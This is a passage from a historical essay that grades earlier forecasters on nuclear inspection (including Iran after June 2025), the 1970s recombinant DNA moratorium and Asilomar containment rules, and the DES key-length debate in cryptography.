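| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
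| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

At 8 kg per bomb, the 80 kg of uncertainty in the example is enough for ten bombs. The time limits are not always strict enough either. The IAEA estimates that a country with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly check might come too late. The consultants of 1946 were concerned about this kind of risk when they argued that no nation should hold such material.

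Governments added two more controls after earlier ones failed. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what equipment they will sell and under what conditions. The Additional Protocol of 1997 followed the discovery of a secret programme in Iraq. Countries that accept it must tell the IAEA much more about their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit places outside the declared sites, usually at a day's notice.

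Because the protocol is voluntary, inspectors can still be limited to declared sites. A proposed American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia would limit them this way, though they could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

### How inspection has performed

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they never accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty, left it and tested a bomb.

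This is a better record than the consultants would have expected, but inspections were not the only reason for it. Many governments never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave up pursuing one under American pressure. Inspectors also had an easier task under the treaty than they would have had under the consultants' plan. The consultants wanted no country to have atomic weapons, and in such a world a few hidden bombs could give a cheating country a decisive advantage. A cheating country gains much less while the great powers keep large arsenals.

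South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. It disclosed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared its records of uranium production with the material it still had and found no sign that it had kept any weapons. The check worked well because the government gave inspectors access to its records and buildings.

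Iraq's secret enrichment programme supports the consultants' case. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enrichment, some of it at the same site. The IAEA discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The consultants had worried that inspectors would miss a newly invented method, but the methods they missed in Iraq included electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned. If every enrichment plant had belonged to an international authority, the Iraqi equipment would have been illegal, but someone would still have had to find it.

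In North Korea the inspectors did detect the problem. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It refused access to two sites that might have explained the difference, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years before breaking down. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than thirteen years' warning of the test, longer than the consultants had hoped for, but did not manage to prevent it.

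### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The dispute was about uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain for more than six years. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Israel's bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, began that day and made the visit impossible.

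Iran suspended cooperation later that month. The agency's last estimate of its stock of highly enriched uranium, dated 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The uranium was enriched to up to 60%, so it contained as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's threshold. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of such material within one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

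The IAEA board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council several times (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, notes that new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

Despite this apparent support for Baruch's argument, Acheson and Lippmann seem to have been right that the veto was not the main obstacle. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions that no permanent member could block. Western governments used it in September 2025 to bring back six resolutions, but a year later the inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

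An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman blamed the attacks for any supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the board's original finding, which came a day before the bombing, but they are a more plausible explanation for Iran's refusal to admit inspectors since then. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president threatened its nuclear sites, and that information about its programme must stay confidential. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to fear inspection in 1946, since inspectors' findings could have helped the Americans choose targets.

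In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but that reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

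The Franck committee proposed treating any attempt to obstruct the inspectors as a rejection of the whole agreement. Governments have not treated Iran that way. It remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. Under the 1946 plan, Iran could not legally have owned an enrichment plant or the uranium from one. But it could have seized an international plant on its territory, and other governments would have faced much the same choice between negotiation and force.

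### Marks for the planners

Bohr was right about the harm, because the arms race he warned of took place, but his proposal was too general to grade on the control point or the institution. Bush and Conant were partly right about the institution, because they foresaw international inspectors but paired inspection with a free exchange of science. The other two groups wrote enough to be graded on every criterion.

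| Question | Franck committee | Oppenheimer and the other consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Right: it foresaw an arms race that would put whole cities at risk | Right: they saw that a peaceful programme could supply or hide a military one |
| Pace | Right: its upper figure for the first Soviet bomb matched the test | Wrong: they expected the American position to change profoundly in five to twenty years, and the Soviet test came in just over three |
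| Control point | Right: inspectors still keep accounts of uranium and the materials made from it | Partly right: they chose uranium and the plants that process it, but expected too much of denaturing |
| Institution | Partly right: the IAEA keeps such accounts, but cannot ration ore or limit stockpiles | Wrong: nations kept their mines and plants, and inspection became the main safeguard |
| Agreement | Wrong: it thought that only a lack of trust, and not a lack of desire, could prevent agreement | Not addressed: they left other governments' consent to the negotiators |

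The consultants' unlimited access to the secret facts helped them most with uranium. It did not prevent their overstatement about denaturing, which Oppenheimer helped to correct within a month. They also underestimated inspectors, which is hard to attribute to optimism, but their low opinion of inspection did strengthen the case for their own plan. Their description of how inspection could fail was accurate for Iraq, but they wrongly assumed that a system with such faults could not be worth having.

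## Recombinant DNA, 1971–2026: the moratorium, laboratory containment and what was left out

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues throughout the world not to do certain experiments, going further than Leo Szilard, who had asked physicists to withhold results they already had. The biologists feared that bacteria carrying spliced genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Scientists held off for seven months, then met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules for containment, the use of physical barriers and weakened organisms to keep engineered microbes inside a laboratory. The feared disease never appeared, and the longest disputes were over subjects the organisers had left off the agenda.

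### How scientists splice genes

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. To splice in a foreign gene, a scientist removes plasmids from bacteria and opens them with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence of chemical letters occurs. *Eco*RI cuts at GAATTC, at slightly different points on the two strands, which leaves each end with a single-stranded tail reading AATT. Because A pairs with T, any two of these tails will stick together, whether the DNA came from a frog or a virus. A second enzyme seals the join. Bacteria can then take up the new loop and copy it every time they divide.

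In random DNA, a given sequence of six letters turns up about once every 4,096 (4⁶) letters. The monkey virus SV40 has a circle of DNA about 5,200 letters long, and the enzyme *Eco*RI, which cuts at a specific six-letter sequence, happens to cut it only once. A single cut opens the circle without breaking it into pieces, so the virus was convenient to splice.

The foreign DNA in recombinant bacteria was less than a thousandth of the total, and Talbot (1983) points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that nobody was making half-bacterium, half-frog creatures. But a single gene can enable a bacterium to make a toxin or resist an antibiotic, and *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, has relatives that live in everyone's gut and exchange genes with other species.

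### Berg's postponed experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, to carry foreign genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put the virus's own genes into *E. coli*, which would copy them for study. Mertz described her plan on a summer course in June 1971, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that he was worried the experiment might cause cancer in people.

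People had already been exposed to SV40. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how makers of early polio vaccine grew it in monkey kidney cells and unknowingly included the virus in some batches. By 1962 many recipients had antibodies to SV40. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that when Berg tested his staff in 1973, all of them had antibodies too, and nobody had reported an illness. This was only mildly reassuring, because cancers can take decades to appear and a gut bacterium might deliver the virus's genes in a way that the virus could not.

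Berg at first saw no real danger, but after consulting colleagues, including the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he suspended the work in the winter of 1971. His laboratory had by then joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody put the result into a living cell. In June 1972 Mertz used *Eco*RI to make such molecules much more easily. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser. Mertz also objected more broadly that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

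Berg wrote in 2008 that he had deferred the experiments until he could be sure the risk was "nonexistent". No experiment can meet that standard, and the rules biologists later drew up did not use it.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, a geneticist at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), spliced together two plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance and got bacteria to copy the result. Later that year they did the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Boyer described the first experiment at a conference in New Hampshire in June, and most of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), asked the Academy to form a committee and, if necessary, recommend guidelines.

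The Academy turned to Berg. Other scientists were already requesting plasmids, and some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

Berg and ten colleagues, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published their appeal in July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where such strains did not already exist. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked for great care in splicing ordinary animal DNA, which might contain hidden virus genes.

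The signers asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also proposed that scientists hold an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Not everyone abroad trusted the Americans' motives for the moratorium. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague suggest that the Americans were setting up a closed shop, since they had obtained the first interesting results and now wanted everyone else to stop. But nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that scientists observed it universally.

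### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people from 15 countries attended the conference, as well as reporters. Almost a third came from outside the United States, including 35 European scientists. Nearly all were molecular biologists. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, counts a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to speak about hazards. He offered instead to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him.

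David Baltimore, another MIT biologist, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from discussion. That left the narrower technical question of which experiments could safely resume and under what precautions.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Paul Berg and four other organisers published in 1975, proposed that scientists estimate the risk of each experiment and match the containment to it. Physical barriers would keep microbes in the laboratory. As biological barriers, scientists would develop bacteria that could not survive in nature and plasmids that could not move into other bacteria.

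| Risk | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and plasmids | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | Existing ones for some work, the safest available for the rest | Most DNA from frogs, insects and other simpler animals |
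| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | DNA from mammals and birds, and most animal-virus DNA |
| High | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste | Weakened and rigorously tested | Genes that could make a microbe severely harmful |

The conference participants agreed that most of the work should proceed, although *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the conference as extending the moratorium. Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

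Some prominent scientists dissented. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he wanted the pause to end without special rules. Lederberg worried that provisional guidelines would become law. Stanley Falkow, a specialist in plasmids, later complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest bans fell on people who worked with bacteria. The virologists' dominance mattered because the organisers were forecasting how bacteria would behave. Fredrickson notes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes or in how microbes live in nature. The organisers acknowledged that they would need help from specialists in bacterial infection.

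### From guidelines to funding conditions

The NIH committee that Berg had asked for first met the day after Asilomar ended. Its guidelines, which the NIH issued in the summer of 1976, defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was much like a hospital's microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Three further levels, EK1 to EK3, described how disabled the bacteria were. Laboratories could trade one kind of protection for the other. For example, experiments with primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with the more heavily tested EK3.

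A strain qualified as EK2 only if no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the spliced DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains about 10¹² bacteria, so even at that rate about 10,000 would survive, which was a reason to limit quantities. The Asilomar organisers had expected suitable strains in the near future, but the NIH certified the first EK2 strain only in December 1976. Its creator, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, had made it sensitive to bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature.

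The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by making them a condition of its grants, and other federal agencies that funded research did the same. Each university had to have a biosafety committee to oversee the work. The NIH's own committee began with 14 members, all scientists, and soon added a professor of government and a bioethicist. From 1978, at least six of its 25 members had to come from fields such as law, public health and the environment, and each local committee needed two members with no ties to the university.

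Funding conditions and local oversight did not stop a UCSF laboratory from breaking the NIH rules as it raced to clone the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, began using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that colleagues realised the mistake on 4 February, but the work went on until 3 March. The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones, and no harm followed. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

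### Testing the hazard forecast

The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. In 1975 British researchers fed it to volunteers and found that it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that spliced DNA could not make it cause disease. Biologists also discovered that year that most animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells edit out but bacteria cannot. A random piece of mammalian DNA was therefore much less likely to make a working protein in *E. coli* than the organisers of Asilomar had supposed.

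Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, ran the most direct test of the fear about tumour viruses. They used polyoma, which infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Their team spliced the virus's DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli* inside a maximum-containment laboratory, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They then tested the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal an infection even in a mouse that seemed healthy. None of the mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA became infected.

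The team did infect mice another way, by splicing two copies of the viral DNA, end to end, into a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria. Injecting this material infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself did. Splicing a single copy into a plasmid breaks the circle of viral DNA, but two copies end to end contain one complete set of viral genes that a mouse cell can release. Some biologists objected that the experiments had revealed a new route of infection. They were right, though this route required an injection, two joined copies of the viral DNA and a phage.

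An experiment that finds no infections can only set an upper limit on the risk. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. But if each mouse had received a billion bacteria, and each bacterium had the same independent chance of infecting it, the upper limit for one bacterium would be about 3 in 100 billion.

Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published these results in 1979, too late to be the main public basis for the first big relaxation. In December 1978, the NIH had already lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest from the guidelines. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, nearly always to loosen them.

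### Exaggerated or reasonable

The relaxation of the rules tested whether containment had been preventing an outbreak. Biologists went on to do millions of experiments, most of them under no special rules, and after twenty years Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. They wrote that the "overwhelming assessment" favoured those who had said in the 1970s that there was no risk at all. Talbot had drawn a milder conclusion in 1983, writing that scientists had initially overestimated the hazards.

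The case for the pause depends on what people knew in 1974. Berg later said that no data showed a health risk and none ruled it out. A seven-month delay was a minor setback compared with even a small chance of spreading a cancer gene through human guts. The organisers also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected, and proposed that the rules change as evidence came in.

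This defence works better for the pause than for what followed. The strict rules stayed in force for eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that the relaxed guidelines soon made obsolete. Some of the reassuring evidence was about ordinary bacteriology, so scientists might have reached the Falmouth conclusion sooner if more people who studied gut bacteria had helped draw up the risk classes in 1975.

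### Cambridge and Congress

The organisers had planned for escaping microbes but not for how local residents would respond to the research. In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the work at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city council stopped all P3 and P4 research for six months and appointed a review board whose members had known nothing about recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

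They studied the question for several months, listened to more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions such as a city biohazards committee and inspections. The council agreed. Laypeople had in effect endorsed the scientists' plan and tightened it slightly. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, which suggests that the ordinance did little to deter companies.

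Many scientists had feared much worse from Congress, where members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. None reached the floor of either house. Lederberg had worried that guidelines would become law, and they did in Cambridge, several other towns and two states. They did not become national law, and the NIH relaxed its rules instead. Berg and Singer thought scientists had avoided restrictive national legislation partly by being open about the risks, although disagreements within Congress also helped.

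### Companies and patents

Private companies did not need NIH grants, so the failure of the bills left them outside the rules. From 1980 the NIH let them register voluntarily, and 51 had done so by 1983. Some asked permission to exceed the ten-litre limit, for instance to make human insulin. Companies had good reasons to cooperate, including fear of a new law and bad publicity, but the NIH could not have compelled them.

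Boyer had co-founded one of these companies, Genentech, in 1976. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech hired chemists to build an artificial gene. The guidelines were strict about unknown fragments of human DNA, and an artificial gene contained none. Yi treats this as a way round the rules, which it was, but it was also safer by the reasoning used at Asilomar, where the organisers had assigned well-understood DNA to lower containment.

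The patents are harder to reconcile with the spirit of the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the Berg letter and three months before Asilomar. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. When Cohen was questioned about the patent in 1976, he said that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Szilard had also used a patent to try to govern a dangerous technology, with little success. Stanford received its patent only in December 1980, after the NIH had dropped many of its restrictions. The patent earned more than $250 million but had little to do with safety.

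In the same 2008 essay, Berg concluded from the industry's growth that publicly funded scientists should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that he doubted a meeting like Asilomar could happen again.

### Field release and European law

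Containment does not obviously apply to a microbe or crop that someone wants to release. The organisers foresaw this at least in outline, warning of serious longer-term problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The 1976 guidelines banned deliberate release.

In 1983 the NIH made an exception for a trial of bacteria that researchers had altered to protect crops from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed much of biotechnology, sued because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. A federal judge stopped the trial in 1984. In 1987 a company made the first authorised release, on a Californian strawberry field. By then the American government had divided oversight of biotechnology among the agencies that already regulated food, drugs, pesticides and plants.

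The European Community chose new laws instead. In 1990 it adopted one directive on using modified microbes in closed facilities and another that required a risk assessment and official consent before modified organisms could be released. Public opposition grew over the following decade, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law on releases also covered organisms made with newer gene-editing methods.

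European law covers an organism because of how it was made, whatever its traits. In 1995 Berg and Singer criticized American agencies for a similar approach, calling it scientifically indefensible to examine a plant with one known genetic change more strictly than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. But they also admitted that the debate scientists started in the 1970s had focused mainly on the novelty of the technique. Asilomar's risk classes depended on the DNA and the host, but they applied only to spliced organisms.

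### Human genes and deliberate misuse

Berg and Singer defended leaving human genetic engineering off the agenda at Asilomar in 1975. They said the organisers did so deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were speculative and "certainly not imminent". *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a long article on the subject that *Medical World News* had already published in May 1973. Only five years after Asilomar, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put spliced genes into the bone-marrow cells of two patients abroad without his university's approval. The NIH punished him by restricting his grants.

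*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that the NIH committee on recombinant DNA had less to do by the early 1980s and took on the review of human gene transfer. Its review of the first trial was far more contentious than the quiet technical review of 1975. After a split vote in 1988, the NIH director asked for unanimity, and the committee then approved the plan 13 to 0, with one abstention. Rifkin sued over the review process, and doctors treated the first patient on 22 May 1989, according to the investigator's memoir, *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. Berg had proposed the committee to deal with one danger, and it proved useful for another that he and his colleagues had set aside. Its review did not make the trials safe, however, and Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial in Pennsylvania in 1999.

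Military use, which Baltimore also excluded, was a real threat. The Soviet Union had begun expanding a secret biological weapons programme shortly before Asilomar, and its scientists used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This was close to the first type of experiment in the Berg letter. An international ban on biological weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference, but it had no inspectors. The voluntary pause, observed by scientists who published their work, could not stop secret weapons research.

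Worries about the misuse of open research returned in 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers declared a pause of their own in 2012, and the American government later stopped funding some such experiments for three years.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", which marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the agenda included biological weapons, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. Participants also discussed "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules and might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. No one could yet make such bacteria, but scientists were already asking colleagues not to, as they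 had with some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until officials had written a new policy. He gave them 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The NIH asked grant holders to identify affected work and suspended dozens of projects, but officials missed the September deadline for the new policy.

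Like the 1976 guidelines, the order controlled research through federal funding, so it did not cover research funded in other ways. It directed officials to devise a strategy for that research and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to control it. In 1977, a federal committee had recommended legislation to cover private industry.

### Marks for the organisers of Asilomar

| Question | Mark | Reason |
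|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly right | They greatly overestimated the danger of ordinary spliced bacteria, but NIH rules still restrict adding drug resistance to dangerous microbes and cloning powerful toxins |
| Pace | Partly right | They expected research to move very quickly, which it did, but weakened strains and useful products took longer than they hoped |
| Control point | Partly right | Containment and weakened strains suited laboratories, but not field release, human treatment or secret weapons work |
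| Institution | Right | The NIH committee matched precautions to risk and relaxed them as evidence came in, as they had proposed |
| Agreement | Not addressed | They appealed to scientists and got their cooperation, but made no clear forecast about scientists, companies or the public |

The mark for the institution should be discounted somewhat, because Berg and his colleagues asked for the committee and drafted its first rules. They deserve credit only for how it worked afterwards. Regulators often find it easier to add rules than to remove them, but this committee removed most of its own within a decade. Watson gets "right" on the harm from ordinary experiments. Lederberg gets "partly right" on agreement, because local governments did turn guidelines into law.

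The organisers' main error was to be too pessimistic about accidents, and they made it mainly because their expertise was of the wrong kind. They knew better than anyone how to put a gene into a bacterium, but other people knew more about what the bacterium would do in a gut. Optimism is a poor explanation for this error, and the organisers did not stand to profit from the alarm, which delayed their own experiments. They did show some optimism in their hopes for early products, and perhaps in believing that they could settle safety first and leave the politics for later.

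## Cryptography, 1975–1982: key lengths and the freedom to publish

While biologists were restricting their own experiments, academic cryptographers were resisting the National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted some of their work kept quiet. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to exchange secrets. They were also warning officials that a proposed government cipher was too easy to break, and in 1998 a machine broke it in 56 hours.

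### Secrets between strangers

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is a number that determines how the procedure scrambles it. Eavesdroppers can often find out the procedure, so secrecy has to come from the key. Until the 1970s the sender and receiver needed the same key, and one had to get it to the other safely beforehand, perhaps by courier.

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, argued that sending secret keys by courier would not work for commercial computer networks. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately, so 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys and a million would need about 500 billion. Businesses also deal with people they have never met and would not want to wait for a key to arrive. They would need digital signatures too, because otherwise a dishonest stockbroker could forge a client's order, and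 a client could disown a real order that had lost money.

The paper's main proposal was public-key cryptography, which gives each user two keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and working out the private key from the public one would take impractically long. Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a full system of this kind. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised one in 1977, known as RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

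Diffie and Hellman had a method for two people to agree on an ordinary key in public. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. The first person secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The second secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the 6th power, and the second raises 8 to the 15th. Dividing by 23 leaves both with a remainder of 2, which is their key, because both have in effect calculated 5⁹⁰. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not 6 or 15. She could soon find such small numbers by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

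According to a declassified internal NSA history, government cryptologists had discovered the RSA technique five years before Rivest's team and still considered it secret. The agency had reviewed Rivest's grant application, but the wording was so general that nobody noticed the threat.

### Trying every key

The National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher for the government's unclassified data. It asked for designs a second time in August 1974, received one from IBM and published it for comment in March 1975, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key.

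A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. An attacker who has one message in both plain and scrambled form can try each key until one turns the plain form into the scrambled one. A chip that tested a million keys a second would take about 2,300 years to try them all, but a million such chips working in parallel would take about 20 hours. On average they would find the key in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed about seven months to try every 64-bit key.

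Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled first estimating that a search machine would cost $650 million and find one key a week. By the time he and Hellman published, they had reduced the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would find one key a day. Such a machine could find about 1,800 keys in five years, at roughly $11,000 each before running costs.

Officials replied at two workshops in August and September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that participants at the first estimated a machine would cost at least $72 million, would not be ready until 1990 and would probably fail. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, put the cost at around $200 million and did not believe anyone would attempt it. Hellman answered that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years.

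| Estimate or machine | Date | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie's first estimate | 1975 | $650 million | One week |
| Diffie and Hellman | 1977 | $20 million | One day |
| First official workshop | 1976, for 1990 | At least $72 million | About 20 hours |
| Tuchman | 1976, for 1981 or later | About $200 million | One day |
| Michael Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research | 1993 | Under $1 million | About three hours |
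| Machine from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group | 1998 | Under $250,000 | 56 hours for its first prize key |

There were practical arguments against a longer key. Motorola had indicated that making the chip 10% more complex would probably delay it by two years, and another manufacturer said it could not make its high-speed chip at all. The second workshop concluded that 56 bits was adequate "at present for business applications" and that users who needed more could run two chips in series. Even Hellman said DES was probably the best standard available at the time.

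The bureau adopted the standard in 1977. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reported that most of the scientists it had consulted thought DES "more than adequate" for at least five to ten years. It also repeated the bureau's statement that a search on existing machinery would take 17,000 years, which did not address Diffie and Hellman's proposal to build new machinery.

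Volunteers searching over the internet made the first public break of the Data Encryption Standard in June 1997, winning a prize after five months. A second group took 39 days. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke it with a machine that used fewer than 2,000 custom chips to test about 90 billion keys a second. Trying every key would have taken about nine days, but the machine happened to find the right one in 56 hours.

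Hellman was right that the DES key was too short for a standard that would last decades, but his numbers were too alarming. By his tenfold rule, the $20 million machine should have cost about $8,000 by 1993. Wiener's design of that year was roughly three times as fast, so a machine with the original speed might have cost $300,000, nearly 40 times what the rule implied. Either $20 million was too low or costs fell more slowly than Hellman expected. The official estimate of $72 million for 1990 was further off in the other direction, at 240 times the $300,000 figure. The Senate committee's experts expected DES to be safe for five to ten years, which seems to have been about right, as far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows. But the government renewed the standard in 1988 and again in 1993.

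The replacement came from an open competition. In 1997 the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited designs from anyone in the world and required the designers to explain their choices. Cryptographers tried to break the 15 candidates it accepted and discussed them at public conferences. NIST picked five finalists in 1999, and in 2000 it chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. This became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Its shortest key is 128 bits, and the million-chip machine would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every key of that length.

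### The agency's part in the design

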